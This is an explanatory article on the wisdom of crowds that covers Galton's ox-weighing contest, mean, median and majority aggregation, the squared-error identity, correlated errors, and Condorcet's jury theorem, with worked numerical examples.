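# The Wisdom of Crowds and Whether Pooled Judgment Beats the Best Individual

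## What counts as a wise crowd

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of many separate answers to the same question, when combined, to come closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. The crowd can be the visitors to a cattle show, the entrants in a football forecasting contest, a panel of economists or a set of computer models. Its members need not meet or talk, as long as somebody combines their answers into a single one, called the aggregate. Statisticians and psychologists have studied the effect for more than a century, and *The Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2004 book by the journalist James Surowiecki, gave it its popular name. Few researchers dispute that aggregates are often accurate. There is less agreement about what to compare them with, because an aggregate can be more accurate than the typical contributor and still less accurate than the best one.

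### Galton's ox

The usual example comes from the 1906 West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a card to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and described the results in *Vox Populi*, a short article in Nature (Galton, 1907). He counted about 800 cards, discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He reported the median, the guess in the middle of the ranked list, as 1,207 pounds. The true weight was 1,198 pounds, so the error was 9 pounds, or 0.8%.

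All three of those weights are slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) found a median of 1,208 pounds in Galton's worksheets and a letter from the organiser that put the dressed weight at 1,197. The median missed by 11 pounds, still under 1%. Galton's handwritten draft has the right median and error but a miscopied weight, so the subtraction does not work. In the printed version, the median was changed to fix this, instead of the weight. The uncorrected figures still circulate, for example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026).

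Galton did not at first report the mean (average). A reader named Hooker estimated it at 1,196 pounds from the published table. Galton (1907) replied in *Ballot Box*, a letter to Nature three weeks after the article, that the full data gave 1,197. Neither man knew that this was the exact weight of the ox. Galton kept to the median because, he argued, a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Most people know the story from Surowiecki's retelling, which uses the mean instead.

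The mean was so accurate partly by luck. The low guesses were further off than the high ones, which pulled the mean below the median and to the true weight. Wallis also cites a later calculation by the statistician Karl Pearson that the guesses had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the mean) of 61.9 pounds. With that much spread, the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically vary by about 2 pounds from one such crowd to the next.

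It is also unclear how ordinary the crowd was. F. H. Perry-Coste, a correspondent from Cornwall, objected that most entrants in such contests were butchers, farmers or other cattle men, so Galton had recorded the judgment of experts rather than ordinary people. Galton answered that 800 was too many for a crowd of experts and that the worst guesses were too far off. He conceded that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards include a line for the entrant's occupation.

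On one reading of Galton's table, half the competitors missed by more than about 38 pounds. Only one card had the exact weight, so the mean tied with the winner, while roughly one competitor in nine came closer than the median.

### Aggregates and scores

The mean adds up the answers and divides by their number, so guesses of 2, 3 and 10 give 5. The median of the same guesses is 3, and would still be 3 if the last person had written a million. A majority vote takes the answer that more than half the crowd gives, so if three of five jurors vote guilty, the verdict is guilty. With more than two options, researchers usually take the most common answer, called a plurality. The choice between these methods depends partly on the question. As Dietrich and List point out, a mean needs a numerical scale, a median needs only an order (exam grades have a median but no mean), and a plurality vote needs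 neither.

Many studies score an answer by its squared error, the gap between the answer and the truth multiplied by itself. Galton's median has a squared error of 121 and his mean has 0, while the competitors' own squared errors average about 3,830. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 20 pounds adds 400 to the total, while two misses of 10 pounds add 200 together. Absolute error, the gap itself, totals 20 pounds in both cases, and a crowd can win on one measure and lose on the other.

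The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

### Four yardsticks

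The oldest comparison is between the group's error and the average of its members' errors. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight to test whether a group judges better than its average member. The individual rankings correlated with the true order at 0.41 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, and the averaged ranking correlated at 0.94.

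That is a large gain, but the average member can be easy to beat. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, analysed a contest called ProbabilitySports, in which players gave probabilities for American football games and earned points under a quadratic rule closely related to the Brier score. Very bad scores pulled the average down so far that 64% of the players beat it.

A second possibility is to compare the crowd with a randomly drawn member. In a price-guessing exercise that Jack Soll describes in the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a person picked at random missed by $45 on average and the mean of all the guesses missed by $1. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, turn this into a definition. They call a crowd wise if

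E[(C − Y)²] ≤ E[(P − Y)²],

where C is the crowd's weighted average, P is the answer of one member drawn by lot, Y is the truth, and E stands for the expected value. If every member has the same chance of selection, the right-hand side is simply the average member's expected squared error. The lottery may also favour people with a good record, which makes the test harder. A crowd can pass it and still be inaccurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on sports betting in which the information given to participants had pushed their predictions off in one direction, and found that the pooled predictions were not particularly good but were still better than the individuals'.

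A much stricter standard is the best member in hindsight, the judge who turns out most accurate once the truth is known. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) calls the winner of a forecasting contest the natural standard. A large crowd will nearly always fail this test on a single question, because with enough guesses someone lands close by luck. The science writer Michael Shermer recounts a jelly-bean test in which 56 people's guesses averaged 871 against a true count of 850, and one person came closer than the average. Luck matters less over many questions, and in the football contest, scored over hundreds of games, only 6 of 2,231 players finished ahead of the crowd.

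However, the best member in hindsight can be identified only after the decision has been made. For someone making a decision, the relevant comparison is with the best identifiable member, the person they would have picked beforehand on the evidence available. *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) reports that averaging often beats the individual whom the group perceives as most knowledgeable, and Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude from their model that pooling is almost always better unless one can pick the best member with certainty. Allen and Webber (2025), however, came away doubting the premise of crowd wisdom in *Consensus, diversity, and the wisdom of the crowd*, after comparing a crowd's predictions of the final English Premier League table over two seasons with those of pundits, football blogs and betting odds.

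The invented figures below show how far these yardsticks can diverge. Five judges estimate the weights of three parcels, in pounds.

| | Parcel 1 | Parcel 2 | Parcel 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 100 | 200 | 300 | |
| Judge A | 100 | 190 | 320 | 167 |
| Judge B | 120 | 200 | 270 | 433 |
| Judge C | 105 | 225 | 300 | 217 |
| Judge D | 75 | 180 | 305 | 350 |
| Judge E | 110 | 195 | 315 | 117 |
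| Crowd (mean) | 102 | 198 | 302 | 4 |
| Crowd (median) | 105 | 195 | 305 | 25 |

On each parcel one judge is exactly right and the crowd's mean is 2 pounds off, so the crowd loses to A on the first, B on the second and C on the third. But each of those judges misses badly on at least one other parcel, and over all three no judge comes close to the crowd's accuracy. The best judge in hindsight is E, who was never the closest on any parcel. Someone choosing a judge after the first parcel would have chosen A, whose mean squared error on the remaining two is 250. A judge drawn at random would have scored 270, compared with 4 for the crowd's mean.

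The crowd does so well because the errors in the table fall on both sides of the truth. This scatter is noise, like that of a bathroom scale that reads a little heavy one morning and a little light the next. Bias is the error that remains after averaging, as with a scale that always reads heavy. Adding 30 pounds to every estimate in the table raises the mean squared error of the crowd's mean from 4 to 944. The crowd still beats the average judge, at 1,197, but it now loses to D, at 450, whose habit of guessing low offsets part of the shared error. The crowd was certain to beat the average judge here, but whether it beat the best one depended on how the errors were arranged.

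### A thousand questions

The stories about oxen and jelly beans are anecdotes, and people may retell them because the crowds guessed well. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) investigated how typical such results are in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*. They compiled 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subject areas, ranging from the populations of countries and the prices of household goods to dog breeds, logic puzzles and the chances of political events. Student volunteers found a body of questions for each subject and sampled from it at random. About 1,700 people in the United States, recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk, gave about 510,000 answers, with more than 100 people per question in each version of the experiment. The results below come from the version in which nobody saw anyone else's answers.

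For numerical questions, the researchers took the median as the crowd's answer, and for multiple-choice questions, the most popular option. They then ranked the crowd among the individuals who had answered the same question. On average, the crowd ranked at roughly the 65th percentile overall, with averages of 66 for numerical questions and 60 for multiple choice.

Both percentile ranks can mislead. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* explains that a median has a built-in advantage. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, which is half of them. A rank of 66 is therefore a gain of about 16 points over a floor near 50. In multiple choice, ties lower the crowd's rank. If 90 people in 100 pick the right option and the crowd does too, it ties with all 90 and ends up near the 55th percentile, although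 no answer could have been better. The crowd got 72% of the multiple-choice questions right, where blind guessing would have got 25%.

When Simoiu and colleagues scored each person, and the crowd, across all 20 questions in a subject, the crowd's average rank rose to 86 in the numerical subjects and 87 in multiple choice. The crowd's answers were the same as before, but the people who beat it on one question were often not the people who beat it on the next. A crowd that is fairly good every time overtakes individuals who are excellent on some questions and poor on others. The same thing happens with the parcels in the table.

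The crowd's rank rises less over a full set of questions when the subject has real experts. Simoiu and colleagues compare two subjects in which the crowd's average rank on single questions was 62. On retail prices, almost no one was consistently good, and the crowd rose 32 points over the full set, past nearly everyone. On country populations, some respondents were consistently good, and the crowd rose only 13 points.

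About one respondent in eight still does better than a crowd at the 87th percentile. The study thus supports a strong claim about typical members and a much weaker one about the best. The researchers also tried to avoid questions on which everybody or nobody was likely to be an expert, so the averages describe subjects where knowledge varies from person to person.

### Surowiecki's four conditions

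Surowiecki makes the bolder claim that, under the right circumstances, groups are "often smarter than the smartest people in them". He argues that the group is more consistent than any individual. In ten jelly-bean contests, according to *The Wisdom of Crowds*, one or two students will probably beat the group each time, but they will be different students, and the group will almost certainly have the best record over the whole series. This reasoning fits the retail prices well but fits the country populations badly, because the same people kept winning on the populations.

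The book names four conditions for a wise crowd:

- Diversity of opinion: each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts.
- Independence: people do not take their opinions from those around them.
- Decentralisation: people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- Aggregation: some mechanism turns the private judgments into a collective decision.

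These four conditions have become the standard popular account, and they are plausible but hard to test as stated. Diversity may mean that the answers are spread out, that people err in different directions on the same questions, or that they use different methods, and a crowd can have one of these without the others. The book also relies too heavily on independence. It says that biased people do a group no harm as long as they are independent, but people can share an error without influencing one another. If five strangers weigh their parcels on scales from the same faulty batch, all five readings can be 30 pounds too high. The list also leaves out competence. Elsewhere the book grants that a diverse group of thoroughly uninformed people will not outdo an expert, so the group's members have to know something, but the four conditions do not specify how much.

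## Why averaging cancels error and when it beats the best judge

The mean of a crowd's answers is mathematically guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the crowd's average member, but it can be less accurate than the best member. Whether it beats the best member depends on how much the judges differ in skill and how often they err in the same direction.

### The squared-error identity

Let T be the truth, gᵢ the estimate of judge i, and m the mean of all the estimates. A judge's error is the judge's distance from the crowd plus the crowd's distance from the truth:

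gᵢ − T = (gᵢ − m) + (m − T).

Squaring both sides gives

(gᵢ − T)² = (gᵢ − m)² + 2(gᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)².

The next step is to average this over all the judges. The middle term disappears, because distances above the mean and distances below it add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(m − T)² = average of (gᵢ − T)² − average of (gᵢ − m)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Variance is never negative, so the crowd never does worse than its average member, and it does better whenever two members disagree.

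The social scientist Scott Page popularized this result as the diversity prediction theorem. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the same relation for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, where they called the spread "ambiguity". Their version also covers weighted averages if the weights are positive and add up to one.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate it. The table compares two such crowds, with rounded figures.

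| Estimates | Mean | Average squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error | Best member's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 95, 130 | 101.7 | 441.7 | 438.9 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 80, 95, 100 | 91.7 | 141.7 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 0 |

The first crowd's average beats its best member, who said 95. The second crowd's average is less accurate than two of its three members. The crowds differ only in their third judge, who is 30 too high in the first and exactly right in the second. The crowd with the worse judge has the more accurate average because the other two judges are too low, and an error of +30 offsets theirs.

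The identity also sets a minimum for the average squared error before anyone knows the truth. The crowd's squared error cannot be negative, so the average squared error must be at least as large as the spread, which can be calculated from the answers alone. If a panel's estimates have a spread of 400, its members' squared errors average at least 400, which corresponds to a typical miss of 20 or more. But as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, close agreement does not imply small errors, since everyone may be wrong in the same way.

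### Bracketing

Averaging reduces squared error partly because squaring penalises large misses heavily. With absolute error, two judges gain from averaging only if they err on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. If the true value is 100, the judges who said 80 and 95 are both low, and their average, 87.5, misses by 12.5, the same as the average of their own misses of 20 and 5. The judges who said 80 and 130 bracket the truth, so their average, 105, misses by only 5, compared with an average of 25 for their own misses.

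When two estimates bracket the truth, their average has a smaller error than the judges' average error, but it doesn't always beat the better judge. If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 95 and 130, their average misses by 12.5, while the better judge misses by 5. If the smaller miss is a and the larger is b, the average misses by (b − a)/2, which is less than a only if b is less than 3a. If both judges err on the same side, their average cannot beat the closer of the two.

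*The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, a review chapter, explains that judges are more likely to bracket the truth when their errors are independent. Two judges who err independently, and who are each as likely to be too high as too low, bracket the truth half the time. If they share a bias that gives each an 80% chance of being too high, but otherwise err independently, the rate falls to 32%. If their errors follow bell curves centred on the truth but have a correlation of 0.5, the rate is one in three.

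In Larrick and Soll's experiments, participants commonly underestimated averaging, expecting the averaged estimate to miss by as much as the judges did on average. This mistake was rarer when the judges' estimates more often fell on opposite sides of the truth, and when the task made this easier to see. Larrick and Soll suggest that people have few opportunities to learn how well averaging works.

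The guarantee about the average judge also depends on how errors are penalised. It holds when the penalty is convex, meaning that each further pound of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Absolute and squared error are both convex, but *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) argues that many real penalties are not. Suppose a prize goes only to an exact answer, half the judges are exactly right and the other half are 20 pounds low. The mean is 10 pounds low and wins nothing, while a judge chosen at random wins half the time.

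### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

The identity describes one set of answers to one question. Predicting how a crowd will do requires some assumptions about where its errors come from. Suppose that every judge has the same bias b and the same noise, with variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and that the noise of any two judges has correlation r. At r = 0, one judge's noise gives no clue to another's, and at r = 1 all the judges make the same error. The expected squared error of the mean of n judges is then

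b² + σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The second term comes from the judges' noise. The variance of their summed noise is n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean.

As the crowd grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but b² and rσ² remain. A crowd of n correlated judges has the same noise as a smaller crowd of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The size of this equivalent crowd never exceeds 1/r, however many people join.

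| Judges in the crowd | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most about 3.3 independent judges, and ten people provide most of that benefit. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for sources whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

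Each added judge reduces error by less than the one before, even when the judges' errors are uncorrelated. Soll told the Fuqua School of Business that going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50. The second person helps even more in this model, where expected squared error falls by 0.5(1 − r)σ² from one judge to two and by only 0.08(1 − r)σ² from 10 to 50.

Bias also limits how much averaging can help. Suppose judges share a bias of 10 pounds, and their noise has a standard deviation of 20 pounds and a correlation of 0.3 between judges. A single judge then has an expected squared error of 500, and adding more judges lowers the crowd's error toward 220. An unbiased expert with a standard deviation of 14 pounds has an expected squared error of 196, so the expert beats a crowd of these judges of any size. When judges have different biases, those in opposite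 directions offset one another, and only the average bias remains.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examines 40 panels of at least ten experts each, who made 10,189 forecasts of quantities with known true values. The experts stated probability ranges, and Cooke recorded where in each range the truth fell. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If r is 0.39, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent experts. Cooke's figure is only a loose match for r, because it concerns positions within probability ranges rather than errors in the original units.

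Cooke's data also cast doubt on the assumption that σ² is stable. One of the averaged forecasts was wrong by a factor of about 100 million, and the running average of the experts' percentage errors never stabilized. Averaging the experts' central estimates reduced the percentage error by less than one point compared with an expert drawn at random. When errors are this extreme, one wild answer can dominate the mean, and adding people makes a wild answer more likely.

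### When two judges beat the better one

Real judges differ in skill. Take two unbiased judges, the better with standard deviation σ and the worse with kσ, whose errors have correlation r. The variance of their plain average is

σ²(1 + k² + 2rk)/4.

The average beats the better judge if this is less than σ², which requires k² + 2rk < 3, or

k < √(r² + 3) − r.

When two judges' errors are independent, their average is more precise than the better judge as long as the worse judge's standard deviation is less than 1.73 times the better one's. The limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.11 at 0.8. At a correlation of −1 it rises to 3, the same limit as when two estimates bracket the truth on a single question. Physicists face the same choice when they combine two measurements, and *Study of the Log-third-difference method for the computation of even-odd staggering* (2024) maps the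 region in which the plain average is less certain than the better measurement.

A weighted average can beat the better judge even when the plain average does not. If the worse judge is twice as noisy and the errors are independent, the plain average has a variance of 1.25σ², compared with σ² for the better judge alone. Giving the better judge 80% of the weight reduces the variance to 0.8σ². When the standard deviations and the correlation are known, the best weighted average never has a larger expected squared error than the better judge. But people usually have to estimate these quantities from limited records. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that few weighting schemes outperform the simple average, whose success depends strongly on the ratio of the forecasts' error variances.

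Adding more judges can also make up for their lower accuracy. If three judges, each twice as noisy as the best one, join that judge and all the errors are independent, the plain average has a variance of 0.81σ². Correlation between errors limits this effect too. In a very large crowd of judges with standard deviation kσ, the variance of the mean approaches rk²σ², so the crowd beats the best judge only if k is below 1/√r. At r = 0.3, the judges can be no more than 1.83 times as noisy as the best.

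### Picking a judge under uncertainty

These calculations assume we already know who the better judge is. Davis-Stober and colleagues allow for doubt about this, because their definition of a wise crowd compares the crowd with a member chosen at random. Their model gives each judge a separate bias and variance, lets the judges' errors correlate, and treats the truth as uncertain. It assumes no particular shape for the distributions, though they note that another measure of accuracy, such as absolute error, could change the conclusions.

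If the judgments are weighted equally and the lottery gives each judge the same chance, every crowd passes this test because of the squared-error identity. The test is informative when the lottery favours the better judges. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that pooling beats choosing an expert without being certain of picking the best one, even when judgments are biased and correlated.

Suppose five judges make unbiased, independent estimates. One is an expert whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, while the other four judges' errors have a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error is 25 for the expert, 400 for each of the others and 65 for the mean of all five. Someone who knows which judge is the expert does better to use that estimate alone. But someone who picks the expert with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the other four, has an expected squared error of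 400 − 375p, which is below 65 only if p is above about 89%.

If the errors in this example have a correlation of 0.3, the mean's expected squared error rises to 132 and the required probability falls to 71%. The crowd still has an advantage over an uncertain choice of judge, but choosing a judge with a good record of past performance might now beat it.

In the model of Davis-Stober and colleagues, crowds also gain most when one judge tends to be high when another is low, not when judgments are independent, as is commonly thought. This is consistent with the correlation formula, in which a negative r reduces the error further than r = 0 does. But this is mainly an option for small groups. Because a variance cannot be negative, the average correlation r among n equally noisy judges cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two judges and −0.01 for 101.

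### Does disagreement make a crowd accurate?

More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, even though the identity subtracts the spread of answers from the average error. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, argue that nobody can change the spread while holding the average error fixed. If three judges say 95, 100 and 105 when the truth is 100, the spread is 16.7. If they say 80, 100 and 120, the spread rises by 250 to 266.7, but the average squared error rises by the same amount, so the crowd is exactly as accurate as before.

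This objection is correct, and Krogh and Vedelsby already state the necessary condition. They write that greater disagreement improves the result "while not increasing individual generalization errors", meaning the networks' errors on new cases. Their experiment shows how hard it can be to meet this condition. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple curve from 200 examples and withheld different examples from each to make them disagree more, but this also left each network with less to learn from. With 40 examples withheld from each, the combined error was the same as with none withheld, and in other versions it could be higher or lower.

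Reia and Fontanari then tested whether crowds that disagree more are more accurate, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict American economic indicators every quarter. For one measure of national output, a wider spread of forecasts was associated, if anything, with a larger error in their mean. The correlation was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four.

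But these correlations do not show that diversity is useless. Reia and Fontanari also replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who were unbiased and independent, but whose answers had the same spread. Averaging works very well for such a crowd, yet the correlations were even higher, at 0.39, 0.37 and 0.44. Hard questions produce both wider disagreement and larger errors, so comparing one question with another cannot show how different forecasters would have done on the same question.

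A more useful notion of diversity is low correlation between judges' errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines diversity this way and distinguishes it from spread among the estimates. In the correlation formula, lowering r always improves the crowd if each judge's bias and noise stay the same. The identity is consistent with this, because judges whose errors are less alike also give more spread-out answers. The evidence from Cooke's panels is weak and mixed. Panels whose experts more often fell on opposite sides of the truth had more accurate probability ranges, but their averaged estimates had larger percentage errors.

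Across 8,650 forecasting contests among economists, Reia and Fontanari found that the mean forecast beat every participant in 1.7% and most participants in 66.8%. In one contest, 85% of the forecasters did better than the mean because four of the 39 were wildly wrong. The mean's squared error was still lower than the forecasters' average squared error, as it must be, but that would have been little help to anyone relying on the mean.

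In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari extended the analysis to 15,455 contests on 20 indicators. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Winner of each contest, known only afterwards | 15% |
| Crowd (mean or median) | about 20% |
| Forecaster drawn at random | 22% |
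| ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values | 31% |

The crowd's error was about two percentage points lower than a random forecaster's. With an average of 35 participants, averaging would have cut the 22% error to about 4% if individual errors had been independent and unbiased. The economists therefore shared most of their error. Reia and Fontanari's simulation supports this, since 85% of the real crowds' forecasts were too far from the truth to be plausible averages of unbiased, independent forecasts. Their test cannot distinguish a lasting bias from a surprise, such as a sudden recession, that throws off everyone's forecasts in the same quarter.

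Siqueira Neto and Fontanari offer another, less convincing argument against error cancellation. They found almost no correlation (0.03) between the lopsidedness of the forecasts and the crowd's error. But a lopsided set of answers can still have an accurate mean, as Galton's did, and a symmetrical set can be centred on the wrong value.

Both papers attribute the reputation of crowds largely to people noticing and retelling the successes. The crowds' modest gain over a random forecaster supports this explanation. Crowds also rarely beat the whole panel, but this is weaker evidence, because even the simulated crowds, with no bias or correlation, beat every member in only 16.3% of contests. Both papers score each contest separately, but Simoiu and colleagues found that crowds rank much higher when the same people answer a series of questions. The winners' 15% combines the results of whoever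 happened to be closest each time, so no one could have achieved it by hiring a single economist in advance.

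## Majority voting and Condorcet's jury theorem

The squared error of a crowd's mean estimate is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Majority voting has no such guarantee. It can make a crowd of mediocre voters nearly infallible, but it can also make a crowd less accurate than its average member. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known account of how majority voting can improve accuracy. Much of the later work on voting and accuracy changes one of his assumptions.

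### The theorem and its premises

In its usual modern form, Condorcet's jury theorem has five premises:

- There are two options, such as guilty and not guilty.
- One of them is correct, whatever the group decides.
- Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option. This probability is the voter's competence, and it is above one half.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is.
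- Everyone votes sincerely, for the option they believe to be correct.

If all five hold, a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its probability of being right approaches 1. For n voters this probability is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

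| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 17 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

A majority vote among 17 people who are each right 60% of the time is about as accurate as one expert who is right 80% of the time, and a vote among 101 of them is far more accurate. Groups must be much larger when their members are barely better than chance. If each voter is right 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 voters for the majority to be right 98% of the time.

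When two voters join an odd-sized group, they can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a single vote and both newcomers vote against the winner. Apart from a common factor, the probability that they turn a narrow wrong majority into a right one is p, and the probability that they do the reverse is 1 − p. Adding them therefore raises the probability of a correct majority whenever p is above one half.

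The second premise rules out questions of taste and is hard to apply in politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a presidential election, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Until someone settles which question they are answering, there is no single standard for judging whether the majority is right.

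Even jurors who all want the right verdict may have reason to vote against their own beliefs. Suppose a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she thought, so she votes to acquit. If everyone reasons this way, the jury acquits a defendant all nine believe is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument undermines itself, since it assumes the other eight vote sincerely, and that people may care about voting honestly. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference for honesty would outweigh the reason to vote strategically.

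The theorem gives the probability before anyone votes. Afterwards, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out, the size of the margin matters. If the winning side leads by d votes, the majority is right with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

Fourteen voters with competence 0.7 are right as a group with probability 0.938 overall, but only 0.845 when they split 8 to 6. By this formula, a 51 to 49 split is equally good evidence, because its margin is also two votes. However, 100 such voters would split that closely less than once in 10,000 votes, so a 51 to 49 result is mainly a reason to doubt that their competence is 0.7 or that they voted independently.

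In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund use the vote to estimate voters' competence. If 60% of a large electorate supports one proposition, the average voter's competence must be about 0.6 or about 0.4, but the count alone does not show which.

### Voters who are usually wrong

Each probability in the top row of the table is one minus the corresponding probability in the row for 0.6. When voters are right 40% of the time, each added pair makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority of 101 such voters is right only 2% of the time, far less often than one voter chosen at random.

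A voter who is right more than half the time overall can also be wrong most of the time when one particular option is true. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each juror acquits 95% of the innocent but convicts only 40% of the guilty. Each juror is then right 67.5% of the time. If the jurors err independently in each case, a very large jury acquits nearly everyone and is right only about 50% of the time, less often than its average member. In *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, Zhu (2013) shows that when the two options are equally common, majority voting can help only if the voters, on average, detect at least half of the true cases and raise a false alarm in at most half of the others.

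The wording of a question can produce this pattern. A panel of climate scientists may be good at judging whether the global temperature will rise, but if the question is whether it will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, few will say yes even when the answer is yes. Their overall accuracy stays high because such a specific claim is usually false, but a majority of them would almost always reject it when it is true.

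With more than two options, a large crowd can be reliable even if each voter is right less than half the time. List and Goodin proved in 2001 that plurality voting becomes almost certain to pick the correct option as the number of voters grows, provided that voters are independent and alike, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose each voter chooses the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3. With 1,000 voters, the right answer comes first more than 99.9% of the time, because the errors are split between the two wrong answers. But if one tempting wrong answer attracts 45% of voters while 40% still choose the right one, a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong. Some well-known puzzles draw most people to the same wrong answer.

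### When competence varies

Owen, Grofman and Feld proved in 1989 that when voters differ in skill but vote independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the crowd grows if average competence is above one half, and 0 if it is below. If the average is exactly one half, the limit also depends on how competence is distributed, and lies between 39% and 61%.

This result concerns only very large crowds. In smaller ones, the majority's accuracy can fall as members join, because the newcomers may lower the average accuracy of the voters by more than the extra votes make up for. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes this as an initial decline. A simple case shows how long it can last. One expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, and everyone has one vote.

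| Voters added to the expert | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 78.6% |
| 6 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 80.3% |
| 30 | 89.5% |
| 32 | 90.1% |

Average competence is above one half at every group size, so the majority's accuracy eventually approaches certainty. But a committee of nine that includes the expert is ten percentage points less accurate than the expert alone, and the other members overtake the expert only when there are 32 of them.

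The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to defend the claim that larger groups are better. One is to draw each group at random from the whole population, so that a larger group does not consist of the old members plus weaker ones. The other is to admit that nobody knows who is competent, so there is no basis for calling the added members weaker. Neither defense applies to a committee that already has an expert with a good record.

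### The same average competence, very different majorities

Condorcet's formula assumes that votes are independent, and uses that assumption to calculate how often voters are right together. Without independence, average competence doesn't determine the majority's accuracy. Suppose three people answer ten yes-or-no questions and each gets six right, for a total of 18 correct answers. The majority could be right on as many as nine questions, if two people are right on each of them, or as few as four, if all three are right on those four and only one is right on each of the other six.

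| How the correct answers fall | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Two people are right on each of nine questions, nobody on the tenth | 9 of 10 |
| At random, each person independently | 6.5 of 10 on average |
| All three are right on the same six questions | 6 of 10 |
| All three are right on four questions, one person on each of the other six | 4 of 10 |

With three voters, a majority needs only two correct answers per question, so a third is wasted, as is a single correct answer when the other two voters are wrong. The best arrangement of the 18 correct answers wastes none of them, and the worst wastes ten. In a very large crowd with average competence p above one half, the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 2p − 1 to 1, or from 20% to 100% if p is 0.6. The minimum occurs when everyone is right on some questions and just under half the crowd is right on each of the others.

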